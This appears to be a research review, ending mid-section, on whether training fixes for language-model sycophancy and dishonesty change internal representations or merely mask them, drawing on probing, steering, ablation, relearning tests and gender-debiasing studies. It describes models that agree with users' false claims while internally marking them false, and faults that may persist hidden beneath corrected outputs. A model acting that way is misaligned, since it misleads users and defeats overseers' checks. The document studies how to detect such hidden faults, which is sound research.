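# Do training-data fixes for sycophancy and dishonesty change a model's internal representations or only its outputs?

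## Data-level fixes and the tools for looking inside a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Many of them are sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users or flatter them even when this makes their answers less accurate. Developers usually treat sycophancy, and dishonesty more broadly, by training the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. This is a data-level fix, because it changes the model only through its training examples and nobody edits the internals directly. Tests of the model's outputs often show a large improvement afterwards, but they do not establish whether the training also changed how the model represents claims, users and opinions. This matters because a fault that survives inside the model might return with an unusual prompt or another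 round of training.

After a data-level fix, a model that used to agree when a user said that Sydney is the capital of Australia might reply that the capital is Canberra. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) describes two possible explanations for the earlier agreement. In "blind agreement", the model had learned to please and made no internal distinction between correct and incorrect beliefs. In "registered-but-overridden", the circuitry that marks any false statement also marked this one, but later components produced agreement anyway.

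The fix works differently in each case, but the reply about Canberra is the same. A blindly agreeing model needs a new connection between the user's statement and whatever it has stored about Australia. A model with an override might lose the override, or might keep it and acquire another signal that outweighs it just before the answer is produced. It might even have learned a simple habit of contradicting anyone who names a capital.

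A model may also repeat a user's false claim because it doesn't know the right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model answers correctly when given a neutral prompt. For example, a model meets this definition if it names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked neutrally but says Sydney when the user suggests it.

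### Making the cue uninformative

The idea behind the best-known data-level fix for sycophancy comes from work on gender bias. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, studied coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. The systems they tested scored the link between "doctor" and "he" differently from the link between "doctor" and "she", with the rest of the sentence unchanged. Their remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of every training example in which each gendered word gives way to its partner while the correct answer stays put. If $D$ is the original set of inputs $x$ with answers $y$, and $c$ is the swap, the new training set is

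$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}.$$

Swapping gendered words is harder than it sounds. "Queen Elizabeth" has to stay unchanged, and in "her teacher was proud of her", an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), the first "her" must become "his" and the second "him". Once these exceptions are handled, "he" and "she" appear equally often beside each occupation, so gender no longer helps with prediction. The imbalance before swapping can be large. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), which arrived at gender swapping independently, found that over 80% of the entities with a gendered pronoun in a standard training corpus were male.

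In one coreference model, the augmentation cut Lu and colleagues' measure of occupation bias by 66%, from 3.00 to 1.03, without reducing accuracy. They also intended the matched pairs to "encourage training algorithms to not capture that concept". Whether training has that effect must be tested, and later work on word vectors found that gender could still be recovered from them after debiasing.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied the same logic to opinions in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They took labelled examples from 17 public language datasets, turned each into a true or false claim, and added a user opinion, chosen at random, that agreed or disagreed with it.

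| | Counterfactual data augmentation | Synthetic data against sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | "The doctor ran because he is late." | A professor disagrees with the claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, then asks whether the model agrees. |
| Variant | "The doctor ran because she is late." | The professor agrees with the same claim. |
| Correct answer for both | The pronoun refers to the doctor. | Agree, since the claim is true. |
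| What stops predicting the answer | The pronoun's gender | The user's opinion |

One step in the recipe affects what the fix could change inside the model. Before training, Wei and colleagues removed the opinions from 100,000 examples and discarded every claim the model then got wrong. They reasoned that if the model didn't know whether a claim was true, the answers would look random to it and it would learn to guess. The training therefore contains no new facts, and if it works, it does so by changing how the model uses distinctions it can already make.

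In 2023, the training made Google's Flan-PaLM models repeat the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer. When the user endorsed an obviously wrong sum, the larger models had tended to agree before the training but almost always rejected the sum afterwards, while the smallest model began agreeing with every wrong sum. However, the test used only wrong sums, because the models could not reliably recognise correct ones even without a user's opinion. A model that had learned to reject every sum would therefore also have scored perfectly. The training data mixed true and false claims, which makes this habit less likely, but the test could not rule it out.

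More recent results are mixed. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Gemma-2-2B on data of this kind. Its rate of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 49% on questions about language research, but only from 90% to 80% on philosophy questions, and its score for accepting delusional statements got slightly worse. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, related method that makes the cue favor a random option and trains the model to answer as it would have without the cue.

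### From examples to weights

Developers have several ways to use such examples to change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which Wei and colleagues used. SFT raises the probability of each token in a given response to a prompt. The model learns to imitate such responses, without explicit examples of what to avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on pairs. For a prompt $x$ there is a preferred response $y_w$ ("the capital is Canberra") and a rejected one $y_l$ ("yes, Sydney"), and training minimises

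$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the model before DPO. The loss depends only on how far each response's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective keeps the new model near the reference. At the start the two models are identical and the loss on each pair is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the Canberra reply and halves that of the Sydney reply, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops to about 0.63.

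Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a reinforcement learning method in which the model generates its own examples. It samples several responses to a prompt, scores each with a reward $r_i$, and reinforces those above the group's average according to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, used it against a model trained to follow planted hints, sampling four responses per question and giving +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one. With one true answer among four and three planted ones, the true answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6.

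All these losses, including the penalties, depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, so any internal arrangement that yields the right probabilities satisfies them equally well. Training may first reach an arrangement that leaves most of the old mechanisms intact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this in small transformers, the standard type of language model, that were trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text from a version with half its rules deleted. The deleted rules' share of the models' output soon fell from one half to near zero, but internally the models continued to treat a deleted rule as equivalent to its surviving synonyms for orders of magnitude more training steps. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. These experiments show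 that outputs and representations can change at very different rates, but neither involved sycophancy, and deleting a rule from the data is gentler than training against an opinion cue.

### Reading a property with a probe

Researchers need access to a model's hidden states to see whether something like this happens in alignment training. A hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector of numbers the model computes at each layer for each position in the text. Each layer adds its own contribution to the vector from the layer below, and the last layer's vector determines the score of every possible next token. Much of the work on sycophancy assumes that a property such as truth varies along a line, called a direction, in the space of these vectors.

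A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states $h$ labelled, for example, as "the user's claim is false". It computes a score $w \cdot h + b$, with weights $w$ and offset $b$ learned in training. The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) defines it as the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. If two examples with the property score 3 and 1, and two without it score 2 and 0, the probe orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to score examples without the property higher.

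The labels need care because a probe will pick up anything that correlates with them. Sycophantic replies agree with the user, so a carelessly built sycophancy probe may detect only agreement. Bajwa and Poesio guard against this by using data in which 29% of the non-sycophantic replies also agree with the user, who in those cases is right.

A two-dimensional example shows the deeper problem. Suppose a model's hidden state consists of $h_1$, which is +1 if a claim is true and −1 if it is false, and $h_2$, which is +1 if the user endorses the claim and −1 if the user rejects it. The output layer computes $h_1 + 2h_2$, and the model agrees with the claim when the result is positive. This model is sycophantic because it always sides with the user, whether or not the claim is true. A readout fix leaves the hidden states alone and changes the output layer's weight on $h_2$ from 2 to 0. An encoding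 fix keeps the output layer the same but makes $h_2$ equal to 0 whatever the user thinks.

| Claim | User | Original $(h_1, h_2)$ | Original score | Score after readout fix | Score after encoding fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Endorses | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| True | Rejects | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| False | Endorses | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| False | Rejects | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | −1 |

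The repaired models agree with true claims and reject false ones, so their answers to these prompts can't be used to tell them apart, but a probe can distinguish them. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the user's opinion from the readout-fixed model with an AUROC of 1.0, even though the output layer multiplies that opinion by zero. On the encoding-fixed model, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

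Real networks encode information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on synthetic tasks and found that they encoded linguistic properties incidentally. Models with smaller hidden states solved the main task just as well, but probes recovered less from them. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, warns that it is unclear what we can conclude from a successful probe, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list this as an issue that needs care. A probe can show that a property is linearly readable at some layer, but not that the model uses it. If the probe fails, the model may still encode the property in another form.

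### Changing hidden states while the model runs

Testing for use requires an intervention. Steering adds a direction to the hidden states during a run and checks whether behaviour shifts. The common recipe takes the difference between two averages,

$$d = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $\mu^{+}$ is the mean hidden state over examples that show the behaviour, $\mu^{-}$ the mean over examples that do not, and $\alpha$ the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, the average example without the behaviour lands exactly on the average example with it.

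In the toy model, the direction from "user rejects" to "user endorses" is $d = (0, 2)$. Adding it to the readout-fixed model does not change the score at any strength. Adding it at half strength to the encoding-fixed model moves a false claim from (−1, 0) to (−1, 1) and flips the score from −1 to +1, so the model agrees with a falsehood again. Steering can therefore make the encoding-fixed model sycophantic again, even though it looked clean when probed, because its output layer still responds to the old direction.

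In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio compared difference-of-means directions with directions from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probe. For deception, logistic regression was better for detection and difference of means was better for steering. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, seemingly in part because of the data. The best layer for steering was sometimes well before the best layer for detection. Steering can show that a direction can change behaviour, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering.

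Ablation tests reliance more directly, by removing part of a model's computation and checking whether its behavior changes. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract from each hidden state its component along that direction. To ablate a whole model component, such as an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text), they replace its output with zeros or with its average output. Deleting $h_2$ removes the original toy model's sycophancy but has no effect on the readout-fixed model's output.

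Activation patching is more selective because it swaps in hidden states from another run. For the Sydney case, one prompt would ask for the capital neutrally and the other would add the user's mistaken belief. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying states from the neutral run into the opinion run finds those sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction finds those necessary to keep it. The results can differ because networks contain backup heads that take over when others fail. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disabling one of them shows no effect.

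Patching one site at a time also misses effects that arise only from combinations of sites. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much it misses in an idealised case where the output is a cubic function of the patched sites. With two sites, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the function's dimensions, because three of the ten terms in a two-variable cubic multiply the variables together. With five sites, it cannot detect 71.4%. Ablation and patching can show that particular states or components cause a behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that a component without a visible effect has no role.

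### Training the behaviour back in

The relearning test trains the model again rather than working on its hidden states directly. If a fix only disconnected a behaviour, a little fine-tuning should restore it faster than a model that never had it could learn it. He et al. retrain their repaired models either on the data that first induced the fault or on unrelated reasoning problems, the latter being closer to what happens to a released model. The comparison with a model that never had the behaviour is essential because some behaviours are easy to learn from scratch. A relearning test can show that something in the weights makes the behaviour easy to recover, but it can't identify or locate it.

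Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked several of these measurements on models whose contents were known in advance. The study tested unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget, using the birthplaces of invented people as the facts to be forgotten. One set of small models never saw these facts. Another set learned them and then had only its upper layers trained to suppress them, with the lower layers frozen, so the facts were certainly still there.

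Probes, relearning and a method that reads predictions from intermediate layers could tell the two sets apart (AUROC 0.65 to 1.00), but questions could not (0.51 to 0.58). Facts are easier to study this way than sycophancy, because a researcher can train a copy of the model on text that never mentions an invented person, while it is hard to find a model whose training text contained no deference.

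Kaleem then applied the same tests to standard unlearning methods, and the tests gave conflicting results. One method, representation misdirection, pushes hidden states on the unwanted material towards a random direction. After this treatment on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, probes recovered the forgotten birthplaces with 10% accuracy, the same as for a model that had never seen them. But when Kaleem retrained the treated model on half of the forgotten people, its accuracy on the other half rose faster than that of the model that had never unlearned anything.

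## What gender debiasing left behind in word vectors and language models

Gender bias researchers found conflicting measurements like these years before anyone trained chatbots against sycophancy. Much of the early work used word embeddings, which are tables that give each word one vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, and the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". Because a word's vector is the same in every sentence, unlike a language model's hidden states, it is fairly easy to check what a fix has left in it.

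### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News articles. The analogy in their title is one that the vectors actually produced. To locate gender, they took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and found the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in these differences. If $g$ is a vector of length one along this direction and $N$ is a set of words that ought to be neutral, their measure of direct bias is

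$$\mathrm{DirectBias} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(\vec{w}, g)|.$$

For 327 occupation words the result was 0.08. The fix subtracts from each neutral word its component along $g$ and rescales what is left to length one:

$$\vec{w}\,' = \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g \rVert}.$$

A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. Direct bias is then exactly zero, but only because the subtraction makes it zero.

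Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran tests whose results did not follow from the algebra. They generated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd workers about each. The share that at least half the workers called stereotyped fell from 19% before the fix to 6% after it. The vectors' completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard benchmarks of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

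Their other concern was indirect bias, meaning associations between neutral words that arise from gender. "Receptionist", for example, was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured indirect bias as the share of two words' similarity that disappears when the gender direction is removed, which was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". They claimed their method reduced indirect bias too, but gave only one example as evidence. After the fix, "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations nearest the softball end of the scale, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" came in. Their measure could not have tested this claim, because it is zero by definition for any two words that have no component along $g$.

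A small example shows what the method can miss. Suppose that vectors have three coordinates and the first is the gender direction.

| Word | Before | After removing the first coordinate and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Captain | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |

The similarity of "nurse" to "receptionist" drops only from 0.87 to 0.80, and its similarity to "captain" moves only from −0.87 to −0.80. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but the second coordinate still separates the three words by their old gender association.

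### What the edited vectors still contained

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for this kind of residue in two published sets of debiased vectors, one from Bolukbasi and colleagues and one, GN-GloVe ("gender-neutral GloVe"), from a different group. That group had changed the loss function of the GloVe embedding method. The new loss concentrates gender information in the last coordinate of each vector, which users can then drop, and pushes the rest of each neutral word's vector to be perpendicular to the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg compared each set with its non-debiased counterpart, after removing words such as "mother" and "queen" that are gendered by definition.

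The clustering test used the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then sorted the debiased vectors for these 1,000 words into two groups without any information about gender. If the fix had removed the association, the groups would match the words' original male or female bias about half the time.

The neighbour test measures a word's bias by the words closest to it. After debiasing, "nurse" may be equally far from "he" and "she" but still have "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" among its nearest neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg calculated the share of male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated it with the word's original bias. They repeated the test on a list of professions.

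The classifier test measured how well a non-linear classifier, trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words, predicted the original gender association of the other 4,000.

| Test | Bolukbasi vectors, before | After | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
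| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Every score fell, but most fell only slightly. The tests also rank the methods differently. GN-GloVe's vectors cluster less neatly by gender, yet the classifier predicts gender from them almost as well as from ordinary GloVe vectors. K-means tends to find the largest split in the data, while a trained classifier can use a much smaller one. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it".

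Some of what remained was probably harmless. The most female-biased words included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and any vector that captures their meaning will reflect a link to women. Gonen and Goldberg did not test whether any application used the remaining gender information. They argued that an application could, because a program that screens résumés might learn from past decisions to favour some implicitly gendered words and then extend that preference to other such words.

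### Why changing the text might not help

Bolukbasi and colleagues edited finished vectors by projection, and GN-GloVe changed the loss, but both left the training text unchanged. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that balanced text would produce cleaner vectors. It proves that projection is, under certain conditions, equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus.

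Their theorem applies to embedding methods that in effect factorise a matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{w,x}$ records how strongly the text associates word $w$ with a nearby word $x$. Such a method gives each word a vector $\vec{w}$ and each nearby word a context vector $\vec{x}_c$, chosen so that $\vec{w}\cdot\vec{x}_c = M_{w,x}$. Let $S$ be a list of pairs such as ("man", "woman"). A word is unbiased with respect to $S$ if the text associates it equally with both members of every pair $(x, y)$, so that

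$$M_{w,x} = M_{w,y} \iff \vec{w}\cdot(\vec{x}_c - \vec{y}_c) = 0.$$

Under ideal conditions, the context vectors are the word vectors multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The requirement then becomes $\lambda\,\vec{w}\cdot(\vec{x} - \vec{y}) = 0$, and projection satisfies it by making $\vec{w}$ perpendicular to every difference $\vec{x} - \vec{y}$. The edited vectors are therefore consistent with a text in which the word is as likely to appear near "man" as near "woman".

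The theorem applies only if the factorisation reproduces $M$ without error, the vectors keep their original lengths, and the projection removes every direction that the pairs span. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled their vectors and removed only the main direction, so the theorem does not strictly cover their method.

More importantly, the guarantee holds only for the listed pairs. A word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policeman" over "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster the words by gender. Data-level fixes can have a similar problem, because a corpus in which "he" and "she" appear equally often beside "nurse" can still put "nurse" next to "receptionist", and both next to women's first names.

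### Swapping words and names in the training text

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues tested this in *It's All in the Name*. They trained new vectors on altered versions of Wikipedia and the Gigaword news archive, then ran versions of the clustering and classifier tests. Strongly biased words still clustered by gender after plain counterfactual data augmentation.

First names were part of the reason. To keep "Queen Elizabeth" intact, Lu and colleagues did not swap pronouns that referred to a named person. If a text about Tom continues "He is a successful and powerful executive", the "he" stays in both the original and the altered copy, so the augmented corpus links "he" to "executive" twice. Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired 2,500 common male names with 2,500 female names of similar frequency and gender-specificity, and swapped the names too. Their best version swapped the gendered words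 and names in each document with a probability of one half, instead of duplicating the corpus.

They scored the clusters on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with gender. Name swapping cut the score by 58% on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. When they gave the projection method the same list of names, its scores fell by only 11% and 1%, so the longer word list doesn't explain the difference. Name swapping had less effect on the classifier, which still recovered the original gender association of 88.9% of words from the name-swapped Wikipedia vectors, although this was the lowest figure for any method they tried.

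Projection also removed information that the vectors should have kept. On legitimate gender analogies, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the best projected vectors had an error rate of 27.1% on Gigaword, compared with 9.3% for untreated vectors. Vectors trained on swapped text did slightly better than untreated ones. So changing the data altered parts of the geometry that projection missed and did less damage to other information, but gender could still be read from the vectors.

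### Retraining the top of a language model

Language models allow a further test, because a researcher can keep the hidden states and replace only the part that turns them into answers. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, did this with RoBERTa, a model of 120 million parameters that reads text but does not write it. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned it to predict a person's occupation from a short biography, using either the original biographies or one of three altered sets:

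- Subsampling drops examples until each occupation has as many women as men.
- Oversampling reaches the same balance by repeating examples.
- Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she", "husband" and "Mr".

They measured how readable gender was with a probe that they scored by compression. Imagine sending the genders of 1,000 people, one by one, to someone who already has the model's hidden states for their biographies. Without a probe this takes 1,000 bits. If both sides keep training a probe on the labels sent so far, they can use its predictions to encode the rest more cheaply. Compression is the ratio of the two costs,

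$$C = \frac{L_{\mathrm{uniform}}}{L_{\mathrm{online}}},$$

so a total of 250 bits would give a compression of 4. The score rewards a probe for learning from few examples as well as for being accurate.

Orgad and colleagues then froze each fine-tuned RoBERTa and trained a new final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. If the fix changed only the old final layer, the bias should come back.

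The table gives two of their measures of bias in the predictions, and zero is ideal for both. The recognition gap is the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in a job and how much better the model recognises the women who hold it than the men. The sufficiency gap takes everyone for whom the model predicted the same job and compares the true occupations of the women, or of the men, with those of the whole group.

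| Training data | Compression | Recognition gap | After retraining the top layer | Sufficiency gap | After retraining the top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 9.45 | 9.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 8.32 | 10.91 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 8.37 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 4.93 | 5.24 |

Subsampling reduced bias in the predictions the most, but its effect was mostly superficial. It did not significantly change how compressible gender was compared with the untreated model, and most of the bias returned when the top layer was retrained. Scrubbing reduced bias in the predictions less, but most of that reduction remained after retraining. Oversampling made gender about twice as compressible as in the untreated model, and after retraining, the oversampled model was the most biased of the four on both measures.

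In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained only a final layer on RoBERTa's original hidden states, without fine-tuning the model itself. Subsampled data still cut the recognition gap from 0.84 to 0.16. This is the readout fix from the earlier toy model in a real system, and it shows that balanced data can make predictions look much fairer without changing the representations.

Subsampling and scrubbing have different effects because they change the data differently. Subsampling leaves every sign of gender in the biographies and only stops gender from predicting the job. The final layer can learn to ignore gender while the rest of the model continues to encode it. Synthetic data against sycophancy treats the user's opinion in the same way. Scrubbing removes many of the signs, so the model has less to encode, but the signs it misses still correlate with occupation. A probe could identify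 gender with 68.8% accuracy on scrubbed biographies, compared with 90.7% on the originals. The probe still worked partly because people describe men and women differently even within one profession. Among biographies of nurses, for instance, "midwife" pointed to women and "emergency" to men.

Balancing the training data can also change a model's internal representations. When Orgad and colleagues trained RoBERTa on coreference resolution, counterfactual augmentation reduced compression from 1.98 to 1.50. The model's accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 6.6 points to 2.3. After the top layer was retrained on the original data, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for an untreated model retrained the same way, so a good part of the improvement lay below that layer. Replacing names with neutral placeholders, without any swapping, slightly increased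 both compression and the gap after retraining.

The probes also measured different things in the two tasks. In the occupation task, Orgad and colleagues probed for the actual gender of the person in the biography. In the coreference task, they masked the pronouns and probed the word for a profession for the gender that people stereotypically associate with the job. A model may need to represent a particular person's gender, for example to work out whom "she" refers to, without associating secretaries in general with women. Finding a person's actual gender in the model's representations is therefore weaker evidence of surviving bias than finding a stereotype.

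Compression scores need a baseline for a similar reason. A RoBERTa with random weights had learned no stereotypes, yet it scored 5.61 on the biographies, higher than the model fine-tuned on the original data. The scores are more useful for comparing versions of one model. Across the occupation models, compression explained 20% of the variation in the sufficiency gap before the top layer was replaced and 57% afterwards. This suggests that compression was a better measure of how much bias could return than of how much was visible in the outputs.

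### Fixes that make a bias easier to read

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that fixes other than oversampling also left biases more readable than before, in this case biases unrelated to gender. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard datasets, a sentence whose words all appear in the other one usually follows from it, so models learn word overlap as a shortcut. The shortcut fails on a pair such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".

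The remedies they tested rely on a second, weaker model that picks up the shortcut. One of them, debiased focal loss, trains the main model with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - p_b)^{\gamma}\log p_m,$$

where $p_m$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities that the main model and the weak model give to the right answer. With $\gamma = 2$, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, while one to which it gives only 30% has a weight of 0.49. The main model therefore learns mostly from cases where the shortcut fails. This changes the loss and not the data, though the effect is much like showing the model the easy examples less often.

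Debiasing improved the model's outputs. On MNLI, a standard dataset, an ordinary fine-tuned BERT (a model similar to RoBERTa) was right on 38.9% of test pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, compared with 75.3% for the best debiased version. But word overlap also became easier for a probe to extract. The probe's compression rose from 3.2 to 4.8 and its accuracy from 88.8% to 93.6%. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, overlap became even easier to extract.

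They compared several methods on seven combinations of bias and dataset. In six of them, the methods that improved behaviour more also tended to leave the bias more readable, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.76. In the seventh, the correlation was −0.26. On another dataset, SNLI, two methods were exceptions because they improved behaviour but made overlap slightly less readable than in the ordinary model.

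One plausible explanation is that a model has to detect word overlap to stop relying on it. A general improvement in the representations is less likely, because probe results for ordinary linguistic properties, such as tense, changed very little. Mendelson and Belinkov noted that a more readable bias is not necessarily bad. The extra information about overlap may help the model avoid the mistake.

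Debiasing does not always cause this increase. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) confirmed on three datasets that other debiasing methods made several such biases easier to extract, but its own method, DCT, made them harder to extract. Probes therefore often detect a bias more easily after debiasing, but this may be due more to the debiasing method than to the bias itself.

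### Later tests and larger models

The timing of a data-level fix also matters. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) probed every layer of several debiased models for the gender of people in biographies. In the last layer of BERT-large, compression was 23.08 without any fix, 20.34 with counterfactual augmentation only after pretraining, and 11.98 with augmentation from the start of pretraining.

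The two fixes scored almost the same on one of their output tests, although the late fix had removed far less from the last layer. On this benchmark of gender neutrality, where 100 is ideal, the untreated model scored 58.7, compared with 84.3 after early augmentation and 84.6 after late augmentation. Another late fix, extra dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), improved all three output scores of the smaller BERT-base and slightly raised its last-layer compression, from 23.47 to 24.63. Alignment training comes after pretraining, so the late results are the closer parallel.

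BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than current chatbots. The evidence from larger models is less direct, because most of it comes from released models and does not isolate the effect of a debiasing dataset. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 base models with the versions Meta aligned by further training. It used activation patching to examine how the models interpreted "black" and "white" where the words could refer to either race or colour. The base models were equally likely to interpret them either way, while the aligned models were 52.2% less likely to interpret them as race.

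Here training does seem to have changed large models internally, but the aligned models showed more implicit racial bias than the base models. The study's explanation is that a model that does not represent race cannot detect when it is about to repeat a stereotype, and the study recommends strengthening the representation of race. If that is right, a model has not necessarily improved when a probe finds less of a sensitive property after training.

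*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports the opposite case, a property that a probe could detect but that had no visible effect. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a linear probe predicted whether the name at the end of a message was male or female with a score of 0.717, well above chance, but changing the name did not affect the model's outputs. The style of the message did affect them, and was much easier to detect, with a score of 0.988. The study involved no debiasing, so the model had apparently never learned to use the name. Someone who probed this model only after debiasing it might mistake the name signal for a suppressed bias.

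*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that probes could detect stereotypes in the middle layers of several models, well before the layers that causally drive the output. A fix that acted only on the late layers could therefore change the model's answers but leave the mid-layer probe results unchanged.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) studied the persistence of biases only through models' behaviour. It gave models thousands of opinion questions with many valid answers and looked for cases where a model kept choosing the same one. It called preferences deep if they survived rewording of the question and shallow if they did not. Further fine-tuning against these preferences reduced the shallow ones by 10.3 percentage points but the deep ones by only 4.5. In Olmo-3-7B, the only model family the study followed through all of training,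 most of the deep preferences were already present after pretraining. This fits the finding that late fixes change less of what a model learned early, but the study did not examine where in the model the preferences reside.

The gender studies show that a good score on the measure a method was built to improve does not prove that the method removed gender information from the model's representations. They do not show that training on better data leaves those representations unchanged. Gender became easier to read with a probe after oversampling, stayed about as easy to read after subsampling, and became clearly harder to read when word swapping began with pretraining. Knowing only that a developer had rebalanced the training data and that the outputs had improved, one could not predict what a probe would find.

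## Three answers to the question: masked, changed, or badly posed

Some fixes for gender bias left the old association in place and others removed part of it, and researchers disagree about which kind alignment training resembles. Some argue that a data-level fix masks the tendency to defer to users, which remains inside the model. Others argue that the fix changes the model internally, by an amount that depends on the data and the training method. A third answer is that the question is badly posed, because a model has to represent a user's mistake to correct it. People who hold different answers can accept the same experimental results but interpret them differently.

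### Masked: the tendency survives under new outputs

Because fine-tuning losses depend only on output probabilities, little pressure remains to remove an old component once a new one cancels its effect.

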